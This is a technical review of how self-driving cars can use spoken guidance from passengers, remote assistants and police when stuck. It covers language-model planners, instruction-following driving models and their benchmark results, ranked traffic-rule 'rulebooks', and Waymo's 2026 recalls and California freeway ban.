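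In one replay of recorded motorway traffic, the passenger asked to move to the left-hand lane while another car was approaching in that lane at 18 metres per second. Jev interpreted the instruction correctly both with and without the predictions. Without them, it changed lanes immediately and crashed 0.95 seconds later, whereas with them it waited 1.5 seconds for the other car to pass before moving over.

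Across 500 such episodes, the predictions reduced the share with a collision from 48.2 to 2.8 per cent. In a simulated motorway merge, the share fell from 26.0 to 2.4 per cent. Even a simple prediction that other vehicles would keep their speed and direction reduced the share in the merge to 2.8 per cent. The more elaborate prediction helped mainly when a passenger asked the car to stop, because it included the braking of the driver behind.

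Looking two seconds ahead may not be enough for a car that starts from rest. If the approaching car in the paper-bag example started only 45 metres back, it would be about 20 metres behind the self-driving car after two seconds. If neither car then changed speed, they would collide 1.9 seconds later. The system labels an action dangerous only when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, so it could approve the lane change even though the approaching car would have to brake. The self-driving car could reconsider half a second later, but by then it might already be partly in the left-hand lane.

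The system instructs Jev to avoid actions labelled dangerous but does not block them. In the merge, Jev avoided them in 98.7 per cent of the decisions where a safe action existed. Blocking them would have changed only one of the 12 collisions. In eight of the collisions, the car was already trapped near the end of the slip road with no safe action left. All tests were in simulation and used exact vehicle positions.

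### Connecting the plan to a full driving system

In *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction*, Seegert, Moller and Betz (2026) connected a language model to Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. They sorted passengers' requests into five categories: asking for information, starting or stopping a trip, changing a lasting preference such as the maximum speed, requesting a manoeuvre, and correcting a mistake by the ADS, which they call "intervention". Interventions cover misread traffic lights and detected objects that are not there. A remark such as "that's only a paper bag" fits this category but has no equivalent in StuckSolver's output.

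The language model turns the passenger's speech into a command with a category, an action and any values the action needs. To limit the speed to 90 km/h, for example, it selects the configuration category, the action of setting a parameter, and the value 90. Separate software then checks the command against a list the developers wrote by hand. It rejects any command with an unlisted action, such as one the language model invented, or a value outside the permitted range, and passes the rest to Autoware.

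After Autoware reports whether the command worked, the language model writes a reply to the passenger. This second step adds about 1.8 seconds, but it prevents the car from announcing, for example, a left turn that it could not make.

In a test with 200 spoken instructions, the system produced the correct command 97.0 per cent of the time and took 1.7 seconds on average. Accuracy fell to 73.0 per cent when the researchers removed the example commands from the model's prompt. Five of the six mistakes in the full test involved the wrong category or action, and in the sixth the system confused sideways acceleration with forward acceleration. The check cannot catch a mistake like this if the wrong command is on the list and its value is within range.

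Seegert and colleagues then ran a simulated trip 30 times. Each time, the passenger started the car, told it that a red light was green, asked for its speed, changed the route at a junction, reduced the speed limit and stopped the car. The system completed 29 trips, and the other failed because of a server error at the company that hosts the language model. Since every trip followed the same script, the results show that the connection is reliable but not that the system can handle a wide range of situations. The system also carried out basic commands on a real research vehicle.

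In the simulation, the system gave the car permission to drive at a red light because the command for correcting a traffic light was on the list. It checked that passengers were allowed to give this kind of command, but not that the light was green.

These systems leave different things for an engineer to inspect after something goes wrong:

| System | What the language model produces | What is easy to inspect | What is harder to inspect |
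|---|---|---|---|
| StuckSolver | A list of manoeuvres and a reason | Which manoeuvres it chose and its stated reason | Why a manoeuvre started when it did |
| LaMPilot | A program | Every condition and number in the plan | How the program will behave in unfamiliar traffic |
| Multi-planner script | A sequence with triggers | Which planner was active and what caused each switch | Events that have no trigger |
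| Autoware interface | A single command | Which commands and values the software permits | Whether a permitted command suits the scene |

A language model can give a sensible explanation that does not match how it arrived at its answer. StuckSolver's stated reason is therefore weaker evidence than a trigger that the software recorded at a particular time.

### When the plan doesn't work

The set of available manoeuvres limits how a car can escape. Neither Jev's five actions nor the five planners in Liu and colleagues' system include reversing. A car that has stopped a metre behind a broken-down van may have to back up before it can steer out, but these systems could not follow a passenger's suggestion to "back up a bit". *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small robot car that had crashed into a wall when it received the instruction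 "Drive normally!" A language model running on the car's own computer detected the crash from the sensor data and adjusted the controller to reverse, and the car then carried on along its track.

A plan can also fail because the first idea was wrong. *LeAD* (2025) describes a simulated car that stopped behind a disabled vehicle on a two-way road with oncoming traffic. Based on the traffic rules and the space available, a language model produced the command "right lane change". A system that issues a single command like this needs a fallback in case there turns out to be no room on the right.

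In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a language model that can interpret images identifies what is blocking the car, chooses a direction of escape, and picks from a list of recovery manoeuvres. Other software checks that the choice is on the list, tries different values for the manoeuvre's parameters, and tests the resulting trajectories before the car moves. If none of them works, the language model receives the result and can choose again. After a set number of failed attempts, the system switches to a fallback procedure.

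The same information would help a passenger. If the car reports that it still detects a solid object in the left lane, the passenger can look and reply that it is a paper bag.

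## Driving models that take instructions directly

A language-conditioned driving model is a neural network that takes camera images and text and outputs a trajectory without first choosing from a list of manoeuvres. This could help a stuck car, because a passenger could ask for something no developer had listed, such as edging forward to see past a van. But engineers have less to inspect when something goes wrong. The model can also drive well even if the text has almost no effect on its trajectory.

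### From images and words to a trajectory

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the two stages of Alpamayo, a family of driving models that NVIDIA publishes for others to build on. The first network receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt as one sequence. It writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. A second, smaller network uses the first network's computations to refine random numbers step by step into a trajectory. A passenger's words in the prompt can therefore affect the trajectory directly or through the explanation.

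The largest version's first network has 32 billion parameters and its second has 2.3 billion, according to its documentation, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). The model uses four recent images from each of six cameras and outputs 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds. A car that pulls away at 1.5 metres per second squared travels about 31 metres in that time. This may be far enough to pass a broken-down car but not to return to the original lane, so the instruction has to stay in effect for several trajectories.

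If a model predicts only where the car will be at each moment, its predictions don't show which way to steer when the car is standing still, because all the positions are in the same place. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts two sets of points. One set has a point for every quarter of a second and determines the speed. The other has a point for every metre of the path and determines the steering, even before the car moves.

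### What a guidance weight does

Some models have a guidance weight, a setting that controls how strongly the text affects the trajectory. At each step of the refinement, the network calculates one change without the instruction, v<sub>0</sub>, and another with it, v<sub>text</sub>. The weight w determines how the software combines them:

v = v<sub>0</sub> + w × (v<sub>text</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>)

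Suppose there is only one step, and the car would move 0.2 metres to the left without the instruction and 0.6 metres with it. A weight of 0 removes the instruction's effect, so the car moves 0.2 metres. A weight of 1 gives 0.6 metres, and a weight of 3 triples the 0.4-metre difference, giving 1.4 metres. If the instruction shifts the trajectory the wrong way, a weight of 3 shifts it further the wrong way.

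Guidance also takes more computing power, so NVIDIA makes it optional when Alpamayo 2 Super drives in its simulator. Using guidance there requires two graphics processors with at least 70 gigabytes of memory each.

### Passenger instructions for recorded drives

The doScenes dataset adds passenger instructions to about 1,000 short clips of real driving in Boston and Singapore. Six annotators wrote what they would have told a taxi driver to make the car move as it did in the clip. They left the instruction blank if the driver would have done the same thing without being told.

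*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) used doScenes to test OpenEMMA, an open-source version of a Waymo research model. OpenEMMA describes the scene, identifies the most important road users, decides what the car should do, and predicts ten steps of speed and curvature. The researchers added the passenger's instruction to the prompt and told the model to prioritise it unless it was unsafe. Each clip took about 20 minutes to process, so this version was too slow to drive a real car.

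They compared the predictions with the human driver's path using average displacement error (ADE). If d<sub>t</sub> is the distance between the predicted and recorded positions at step t, and there are T steps, then:

ADE = (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>T</sub>) / T

A prediction that is wrong by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive steps has an average displacement error (ADE) of 2 metres. A low ADE means the car would have driven much as the human did, but a different path could have been just as safe and followed the instruction equally well.

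Across 849 scenes, instructions reduced the mean ADE by 98.7 per cent, from 6,201 to 79 metres. Both figures are far too high for a few seconds of driving, because in about twenty scenes the model predicted positions far outside the street. In many of these scenes, the car should have stayed where it was, and the instruction helped keep it there. The table shows the results without the most extreme scenes.

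| Instruction | Mean ADE | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.879 m | |
| Best one for each scene | 2.732 m | 5.1% lower |
| Average for each scene | 2.929 m | 1.7% higher |
| Worst one for each scene | 3.110 m | 8.0% higher |

The 5.1 per cent gain is an upper limit, because the researchers identified the best instruction by comparing each prediction with the path the human had taken, which a car on the road cannot do. Some improvement would also be likely by chance, because the best of several predictions usually beats a single one.

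The wording still seems to have mattered. Instructions of four words or fewer increased the error by 11 per cent, while those of 9 to 12 words reduced it by 1 per cent. Instructions that mentioned nothing in the scene increased it by 13 per cent, while those that mentioned only moving things, such as "Follow the yellow car", reduced it by 2 per cent. A passenger's "just go" would fall into the least helpful group for both length and content.

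In one scene, OpenEMMA planned to drive through a crossing that people were using. When instructed to stop at the kerb before the crossing, it planned to stop. But Greer and colleagues, from the same team, warn that a planner may freeze when it could safely continue if it gives too much weight to words like "stop" and "wait".

### Correct, unrelated and reversed instructions

Roy, Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *doPlan*, collected 5,154 instructions for longer drives, lasting from 30 seconds to eight and a half minutes. Nineteen licensed drivers answered the same taxi question. The researchers then tested four models on most of these drives, including Alpamayo 2.0, which appears to be the same model as Alpamayo 2 Super. Each model received the same camera images with four kinds of text:

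- no instruction
- the correct instruction, which an annotator had written for that drive
- an unrelated instruction from another drive
- a reversed instruction, such as "left lane" in place of "right lane"

The table gives the ADE over the next 5 seconds for 4,315 instructions.

| Model | None | Correct | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 3.342 m | 3.307 m | 3.359 m | 3.340 m |
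| AutoVLA | 2.663 m | 2.784 m | 2.846 m | 2.872 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.979 m | 2.100 m | 2.106 m | 2.081 m |
| Alpamayo 2.0 | 1.451 m | 1.834 m | 1.816 m | 1.858 m |

The models' error was about the same whether the instruction was correct, unrelated or reversed. Alpamayo 2.0 was the most accurate model when given no instruction, but a correct instruction increased its error by 26 per cent. An unrelated instruction increased it slightly less.

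One possible explanation was that the text had too little influence. Roy and colleagues therefore varied the guidance weight on Alpamayo 2.0 and measured trajectory separation, the average distance between the trajectories for the original and reversed instructions. If s<sub>k</sub> is the distance between them at the k-th of ten half-second steps, the separation is:

S = (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>10</sub>) / 10

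| Guidance weight | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 (default) | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory separation | 0.219 m | 0.375 m | 0.533 m | 0.679 m |

A higher weight made the model more sensitive to the text, but that doesn't show it followed instructions. A car that always went right when told "left" and left when told "right" would also have a large separation. Even the largest value in the table is less than a fifth of the width of a 3.5-metre lane.

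To measure compliance, the researchers looked at turns that the human driver had begun within 5 seconds. At the default weight, Alpamayo 2.0 moved at least a metre to the requested side 49.3 per cent of the time with the instruction and 48.0 per cent without it. Only about 27 turns qualified, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The high figure without an instruction suggests that the road and the car's motion often indicated the direction of the turn.

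Another check used 129 instructions for which the human driver had moved at least a metre to the requested side. The model made three predictions for each, and in all 387 cases it failed to move to the requested side for the original instruction, the reversed one, or both. Some reversed instructions may have been impossible to follow, for example because that side had no road.

### Instructions for later

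Many of doPlan's instructions are for manoeuvres that begin well after the model's 5-second prediction ends. Roy and colleagues matched 2,161 instructions to the moment when the human driver began the first requested manoeuvre. The median delay was 24.6 seconds, and only 9.8 per cent of the manoeuvres began within 5 seconds. For many of the remaining instructions, the right response was to make no immediate change, so an unchanged trajectory is not always a failure.

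AutoVLA was the only model whose direction clearly depended on the instruction. Its average response towards the requested side was 0.818 when the turn was less than 5 seconds away, and still 0.199 when it was more than a minute away. The other models' responses were close to zero. A car may need to prepare early, for example by getting into the correct lane, but a response a minute ahead could also mean that the model is turning too soon.

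The delays are approximate. Each test began near the start of a clip, not when a real passenger would have spoken. The annotators could watch the whole clip before writing, so they sometimes mentioned things that were not yet visible. The team did not have a second person check every instruction. The models predicted trajectories from recordings and did not drive a car.

Roy and colleagues suggest treating each part of an instruction as pending, active, completed or invalidated. A passenger in a stuck car might give a two-part instruction such as "Wait for the cyclist, then go round the van."

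| What is happening | "Wait for the cyclist" | "Go round the van" |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclist is approaching | Active | Pending |
| The cyclist has passed | Completed | Active |
| The van then drives away before the car moves | Completed | Invalidated |

Without a record like this, the car could set off too early or pull into the next lane to pass a van that had already gone. None of the four models was tested on keeping such a record.

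### When text does change the plan

Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) found a clearer response to text in *GridDriver*. Their model turns the camera images into an overhead view, combines it with a navigation instruction, and predicts the car's position over the next 3 seconds. It can also write a sentence about the situation before it plans. The researchers edited the instruction or this sentence but kept the images the same. The table gives the average changes for the version that receives the car's own motion as a separate input.

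| Edit to the text | Change in the 3-second plan |
|---|---|
| Reverse the direction of a turn | 0.65 m towards the new direction |
| Request a turn where there is no junction | 0.13 m towards the requested side |
| Add a pedestrian warning when there is a pedestrian | 0.46 m shorter |
| Add a pedestrian warning when there is none | 0.49 m shorter |
| Add "Road ahead is free" when the road is free | 0.64 m longer |
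| Add "Road ahead is free" when the road is blocked | 0.55 m longer |

The 0.65-metre shift is similar in size to Alpamayo 2.0's trajectory separation, although the two measures are different. The more important difference is that GridDriver's plan moved in the requested direction. This may be because it was trained on simple navigation instructions, such as "Take a left at the T-junction", and because this version got its route information only from the text. The doPlan models, by contrast, received free-form instructions from people and had no training on that dataset. Even so, an average shift of 0.65 metres does not show that GridDriver would have completed the new turn.

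The edits to the model's own sentence are more worrying, because false statements had almost as much effect as true ones. They show that text can outweigh what is visible in the images, although they do not establish that a passenger who wrongly said the road was clear would have the same effect.

Winter and colleagues also ran GridDriver on a research vehicle, where it produced 9.4 plans a second but did not control the vehicle. This tested its speed and displays, not its ability to act safely on instructions.

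### Following one instruction and its opposite

A stricter test is whether a model can follow two conflicting instructions in the same scene. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts a simulated car from the same position twice and asks it, for example, to turn left in one run and go straight in the other. The model must succeed in both runs to pass, so one that always turns left fails.

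| Test | Model | Single instructions followed | Both instructions in a pair followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| CARLA simulator | SimLingo | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| CARLA simulator | LMDrive | 12.2% | 0% |
| Reconstructed real streets | Alpamayo 2 Super | 13.3% | 0% |
| Reconstructed real streets | Alpamayo 1.5 | 11.7% | 0% |
| Reconstructed real streets | SimLingo | 6.7% | 3.3% |

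Across the six main models in CARLA, 93.2 per cent of the successful runs had no matching success for the opposite instruction. The low scores partly reflect difficult tasks, such as parking in a named space or visiting two places in order. Alpamayo 1.5 completed no pairs on the reconstructed streets even though it had no collisions and never left the road there, so poor driving does not explain all the low scores.

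The tasks closest to a stuck car's situation involve slow vehicles. In one CARLA scene, Alpamayo 1.5 overtook a slow vehicle when asked to pass it and stayed behind when asked to follow. In another, it overtook a slow truck after being told not to. The model can follow a passenger's instructions, but not reliably.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cartender*, trace the problem to the training data. Each recording shows only one thing the driver did, and the instruction merely describes it. If the car was already in the left-turn lane when the driver turned left, a model can predict the turn from the images alone, so it can score well in training without learning what "left" means.

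To avoid this, Chen and colleagues added other plausible trajectories to the same scenes and matched them with suitable instructions. Their full method, which also rewards trajectories that match the instruction, raised the share of pairs in which the model followed both instructions from 23.7 to 57.0 per cent. The test used recorded scenes, without traffic that could react to the car. *Vega* (2026) also reports strong instruction following after training on annotated drives. It gives an encouraging example of three different plans for one scene, but does not show how often the model gets all three right.

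### Training a model to decline

A model that follows instructions more reliably also needs to be able to refuse misleading ones. *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) included misleading instructions in its training data, such as "Change to left lane" on a single-lane road. In its driving test, about 5 per cent of instructions were misleading. Each lasted 1 or 2 seconds, and the model had to continue safely until it received a correct one.

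This training did not make LMDrive robust. *ICR-Drive* (2026) describes a later test in which misleading instructions reduced its driving score on short routes from 70.4 to 36.8, and ambiguous ones to 55.2. On the full set of routes, misleading instructions reduced the score only from 35.6 to 31.2, but LMDrive was already driving poorly there.

For SimLingo, Renz and colleagues generated several possible trajectories for each moment in a simulated drive, including dangerous ones such as driving onto a pavement or into a traffic cone. They labelled each trajectory as safe or unsafe and paired it with an instruction. When a switch in the prompt is on, the model predicts the requested trajectory even if it is dangerous, but the car never drives it. When the switch is off, the model must reject unsafe instructions.

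Half of SimLingo's driving training examples came from these generated trajectories, split equally between the two settings. The model therefore had to learn both what a dangerous instruction meant and when to reject it. The other vehicles in the generated scenes followed fixed paths, so the examples do not show how another driver might brake or swerve in response.

You and colleagues tried six unsafe requests on each model, including parking in an occupied space, tailgating and speeding.

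| Model | Drove safely | Carried out the unsafe request |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

SimLingo never carried out an unsafe request but still failed the safety check every time, so avoiding the requested action is not enough to pass. For four of the six requests, the car had to do something safe instead, and none of the six main models managed this in 24 attempts. Six requests are too few to rank the models, but the result is a poor sign for stuck cars, because a car that only refuses will stay stuck.

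Chen and colleagues reduced the influence of unsuitable instructions by having software estimate, from 0 to 1, how well the scene supports each request and using that estimate as the guidance weight. This reduced the share of infeasible instructions that the model carried out from 53.4 to 14.2 per cent, but the share of feasible instructions it followed also fell, from 61.6 to 43.8 per cent.

Suppose passengers give 100 instructions, of which 90 are feasible. Without the adjustment, the model would follow about 55 of the feasible instructions and 5 of the infeasible ones. With it, the model would follow about 39 feasible instructions and 1 infeasible one. The adjustment would therefore prevent 4 infeasible actions but cause the model to ignore about 16 more feasible requests. That may be worthwhile if the infeasible actions are dangerous, but the model gives no signal when it declines an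 instruction, so a passenger in a stuck car would not know whether to rephrase the request or call for help.

### Testing the models on a stuck car

None of these datasets isolates cars that are stuck. In doScenes and doPlan, the annotators described what a human driver had actually done, so they had no reason to suggest a way out that the driver had not found. Language2Drive includes passing and following, but not starting from a point where the car's own planning has failed. Bao and Li tested StuckSolver on blocked roads, but without giving it opposite instructions in the same scene.

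The passenger of a stuck car usually wants it to act straight away, which avoids one difficulty in doPlan. But a stuck car may be unusually sensitive to the mere presence of text. When Winter and colleagues replaced GridDriver's explanation with a generic sentence, the plan grew by 0.96 metres if the car was stopped, but by only 0.07 metres if it was moving. They suspect that the model had learned to associate explanatory sentences with setting off. If a stopped car moves after a passenger says "go round it", the words may have prompted it to move without guiding where it went.

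A useful test would place the car behind a broken-down vehicle, with an empty paper bag in the left-hand lane, and tell it to "go round it on the left" in one run and "wait here" in another. The test would then repeat both runs, replacing the bag with a concrete block that leaves no room to pass. The car should move only when the passenger asks it to go round and the object is a bag. A model that never moves would get three of the four runs right, so a model should pass only if it gets all four right.

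## When guidance would break a traffic rule

A car can break the law by doing what its passenger asks. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car told to "go round it on the left" has to cross the centre line and drive towards oncoming traffic. Whether it should refuse depends on who is asking and whether the law makes an exception for the situation.

### Exceptions, illegal requests and lawful orders

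A planner that never crosses the centre line is stricter than traffic law, which already lets drivers set some rules aside. The Texas Transportation Code requires drivers to keep to the right half of the road, but lets them cross to the left if an obstruction makes it necessary and they give way to any oncoming vehicle that poses an immediate hazard. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if necessary and safe, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less.

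These exceptions depend on facts that a passenger or remote assistant can often supply. In Britain, a driver may cross the line to pass a van that has broken down, but not one moving at 15 mph. "The driver has got out and put up a warning triangle" is therefore more useful to the car than "just go round". The car still has to check the oncoming lane itself.

Other requests would plainly break the law if the car followed them, such as running a red light or stopping in a cycle lane where that is forbidden. The passenger's hurry does not create an exception, and neither the passenger nor a remote assistant can waive the rule. The car can still offer the nearest legal alternative, such as a free stretch of kerb round the corner.

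Passengers may also phrase an illegal request as a factual claim, such as that a red light is broken. In Seegert and colleagues' simulation, a passenger could give the car permission to drive at a red light by saying it was green. If the light has failed, a different rule applies and the car may be able to proceed with care. The car should therefore check the claim, perhaps by watching whether the light changes or by asking a remote assistant to look.

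A police officer's directions can change what the law requires. In Texas, drivers must obey signs and signals unless a traffic or police officer directs them otherwise. A car that waits at a red light while an officer waves it through may therefore be breaking the law.

### Putting the rules in order

A planner needs a way to compare plans that break different rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every plan a score for how badly the plan breaks it, and a score of zero means that the plan complies. The planner compares two plans on the most important rule and moves down to the next one only if they tie. If r<sub>i</sub>(x) is plan x's score on the i-th rule, plan x beats plan y when:

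r<sub>k</sub>(x) < r<sub>k</sub>(y), where k is the first rule on which their scores differ

Suppose a van has broken down in a self-driving car's lane on a two-way street, and a tow truck is 20 minutes away. The car can wait, cross the centre line when there is a gap in oncoming traffic, or mount the empty pavement. The table gives illustrative scores.

| Rule | Wait | Cross the centre line | Mount the pavement |
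|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions (number predicted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep off the pavement (metres driven on it) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Keep to the correct side of the road (metres driven on the other side) | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Avoid delay (seconds lost) | 1,200 | 15 | 5 |

With the rules in this order, the car waits. All three plans tie on collisions, the pavement rule eliminates the third plan, and the centre-line rule eliminates the second. The planner never gets as far as comparing the delays. Moving the delay rule up the list changes the result:

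| Order of priority | Chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Collisions, pavement, centre line, delay | Wait |
| Collisions, pavement, delay, centre line | Cross the centre line |
| Collisions, delay, pavement, centre line | Mount the pavement |

The middle order works here, but it would be a poor general rule. With delay ranked above the centre line, the car would cross the line to save a single second, for example when the car in front pauses to let someone out. It is better to keep the original order and write the legal exception into the centre-line rule, so that crossing scores zero if an obstruction makes it necessary and the car gives way to oncoming traffic. Waiting and crossing then tie on the first three rules, and crossing wins because it is quicker. If an oncoming car appears, the exception no longer applies and the self-driving car waits.

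The same list can handle requests from people. A passenger can trigger the exception by reporting that the van has broken down, but saying "use the pavement" doesn't change the car's choice, because that plan still ranks lower for breaking the pavement rule. The designers could also add a rule to follow a police officer's directions, just below the rule about collisions. If an officer then waved the car onto the pavement, waiting and crossing would both break that rule, so the car would mount the pavement as long as nobody was on it.

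A ranked list prevents some bad choices that a planner can make when it adds penalties together. Suppose there is no gap in the oncoming traffic for 20 minutes, and the penalty is 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for mounting the pavement. Waiting would add 1,200 points, and using the pavement would add 1,005, including 5 seconds of delay, so the planner would choose the pavement. With a ranked list that puts staying off the pavement above avoiding delay, the planner would not mount the pavement to avoid a delay of any length.

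This strictness can also leave a car stuck. If crossing the line carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision and waiting carries half that, a planner that compares the exact risks will keep waiting, however long the delay. The collision rule therefore needs a tolerance, so that very small differences in risk count as a tie. The choice of tolerance may matter as much as the order of the rules.

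On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the recall report quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which may have occurred together: "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and failing to recognise the construction zone. Reordering the rules would address only the first. If the car does not recognise the construction zone, it will not count any plan as breaking the rule against entering it.

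In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky argues that manufacturers should identify situations where ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary road conditions, and demonstrate what their cars do in each. Regulators could run such tests without seeing the software. In the van example, they would only need to watch whether the car waited, crossed the line or mounted the pavement.

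### Looking up the local rule

Whether a manoeuvre breaks a traffic rule can depend on the state or city. For example, drivers in San Francisco may turn right at a red light, but drivers in New York City generally may not. Engineers can write traffic law as logical formulas for a planner to check. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* that this becomes impractical for a whole traffic code because there are so many rules and exceptions. Their system, LLaDA, instead looks up the relevant rules in the local driver's handbook.

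LLaDA starts with a plan, a description of the scene, and a note of anything unexpected. OpenAI's GPT-4 picks out one or two traffic-related phrases from these, of at most two words each. Ordinary code then finds every paragraph of the handbook that contains one of the phrases, and GPT-4 uses those paragraphs to revise the plan. In one example, a driver in New York City starts to turn right at a red light and someone honks. LLaDA finds the city's rule and advises the driver to wait for the green light.

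Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not give accurate instructions without the handbook. They also connected LLaDA to GPT-Driver, a language-model planner, and used it to adapt a planner trained in Singapore for Boston. The combined system outperformed the planners they compared it with on every measure they used.

A stuck car could use the same method to check a manoeuvre a passenger proposes. If the passenger said "cross the centre line to pass the broken-down van", the system would look for a local exception to the rule and its conditions. The planner could then check whether the scene met those conditions, including that no oncoming vehicle was too close.

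However, the search might miss the exception because it matches exact phrases. If GPT-4's search phrases are "broken-down van" and "solid line" but the handbook uses "obstruction" and "the center of the roadway", the code will not find the right paragraph. The instruction in LLaDA's prompt to answer in fewer than 20 words also leaves little room for conditions such as giving way to oncoming traffic. A newer language model might be able to process the whole handbook, although Li and colleagues warn that irrelevant rules can make the answer worse.

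LLaDA also revises a driver's plan only when someone asks it to, so a human driver who does not realise that a local rule differs gets no warning. A self-driving car could avoid this by running the check on every manoeuvre that a passenger or remote assistant suggests. Even then, the car could find the right rule but misjudge the scene. For example, it could correctly find that drivers may pass a stationary vehicle, but fail to recognise that the van is only waiting at a junction.

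### Whose word counts

An instruction to "go through" carries different authority from a passenger than from a police officer. The table shows what each person's instruction could reasonably change and how a car might recognise that person. Road workers' exact powers vary from place to place.

| Speaker | What their word can change | How the car might recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Facts about the scene, the destination, preferences | Voice from inside the cabin, or a message through the app |
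| Remote assistant | Facts, and the choice between lawful manoeuvres | Secure connection to the company |
| Police officer | Which signs and signals apply, while the officer is directing traffic | Uniform, police vehicle, position in the road, confirmation by telephone |
| Road worker | Movement through the roadworks, where the law gives the worker that power | Stop sign or flag, cones, the city's list of planned works |
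| Bystander | Facts about the scene | No reliable way, and usually no need |

A remote assistant is easy to identify but has no police powers. The assistant can confirm that a legal exception applies or that the person in the road is an officer, but cannot make an illegal manoeuvre legal, as the school bus case in Austin shows. A bystander has no authority to send the car through a red light either, but may still give it valuable information, such as a warning about a hole in the road.

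Recognising an officer or road worker from appearance alone is risky because anyone can buy a high-visibility vest. Combining several clues is more reliable. Suppose that, of every 100 people in such vests who wave a car through a red light, 90 are authorised to direct traffic and 10 are not. If 70 of the 90 stand in the middle of the junction but only one of the 10 does, a person standing there is authorised in 70 cases out of 71, or almost 99 per cent. The car could refer doubtful cases to a remote assistant.

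The amount of proof the car needs should also depend on the request. Stopping for a stranger's raised hand usually causes a short delay, but driving through a red light because someone without authority waved the car on could cause a crash. It therefore makes sense for the car to stop for almost anyone but to require much better evidence before going against a signal. Pranksters could then easily hold up a car, so it would need to call for help if someone kept it waiting.

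Signals can also contradict each other. Futurism describes a Waymo car that stalled while a construction worker waved it on with one arm and pointed a stop sign at it. The cause is unclear, but it may have been the stop sign. A human driver would probably have followed the wave. Software might handle this by giving the most recent deliberate gesture priority over the sign, but only if it could detect that the worker was not waving at someone else.

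Waymo first demonstrated a car following a police officer's signals in 2019, and the inspection company TÜV SÜD later found that Waymo's first-responder programme met industry standards, including for hand signals. But police in Austin have reported that robotaxis failed to follow officers' hand signals and drove round barricades into closed construction zones, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. A review of a car's general ability may not cover every scene in which the car could fail.

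In its July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA also listed failures to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency", as reported in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). These cues matter for authority because, even before an officer gestures, they often show that normal rules no longer apply.

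### The November 2026 recalls and the freeway ban

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand and the other for closed freeway lanes. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These recalls change the software or where the cars may drive, so the cars did not have to go back to a workshop.

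The recall over hand signals followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so presumably the officer had told the car to wait and it set off after losing sight of them. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

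An instruction to wait should therefore stay in force when the officer disappears behind a lorry. The car could keep waiting until the officer reappears and waves it on, or until a remote assistant confirms that the officer has left. An instruction to go should expire quickly, like a remote assistant's "go now".

The recall over closed lanes had a longer history. The table lists the main events of 2026, including the similar recall earlier that year. The dates of the October and November incidents come from Rivers and Wilkins's description of the recall report.

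| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway construction lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| 2 July | Date on the recall report for freeway construction zones |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the problem |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones |
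| 11 November | California's freeway restriction takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files the two new recalls |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. When it filed the recall, it was still working on a permanent fix, and it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, had already banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and two recent incidents in the Bay Area. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this incident to 5 November, so it may be separate from the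 9 November incident in the recall report.

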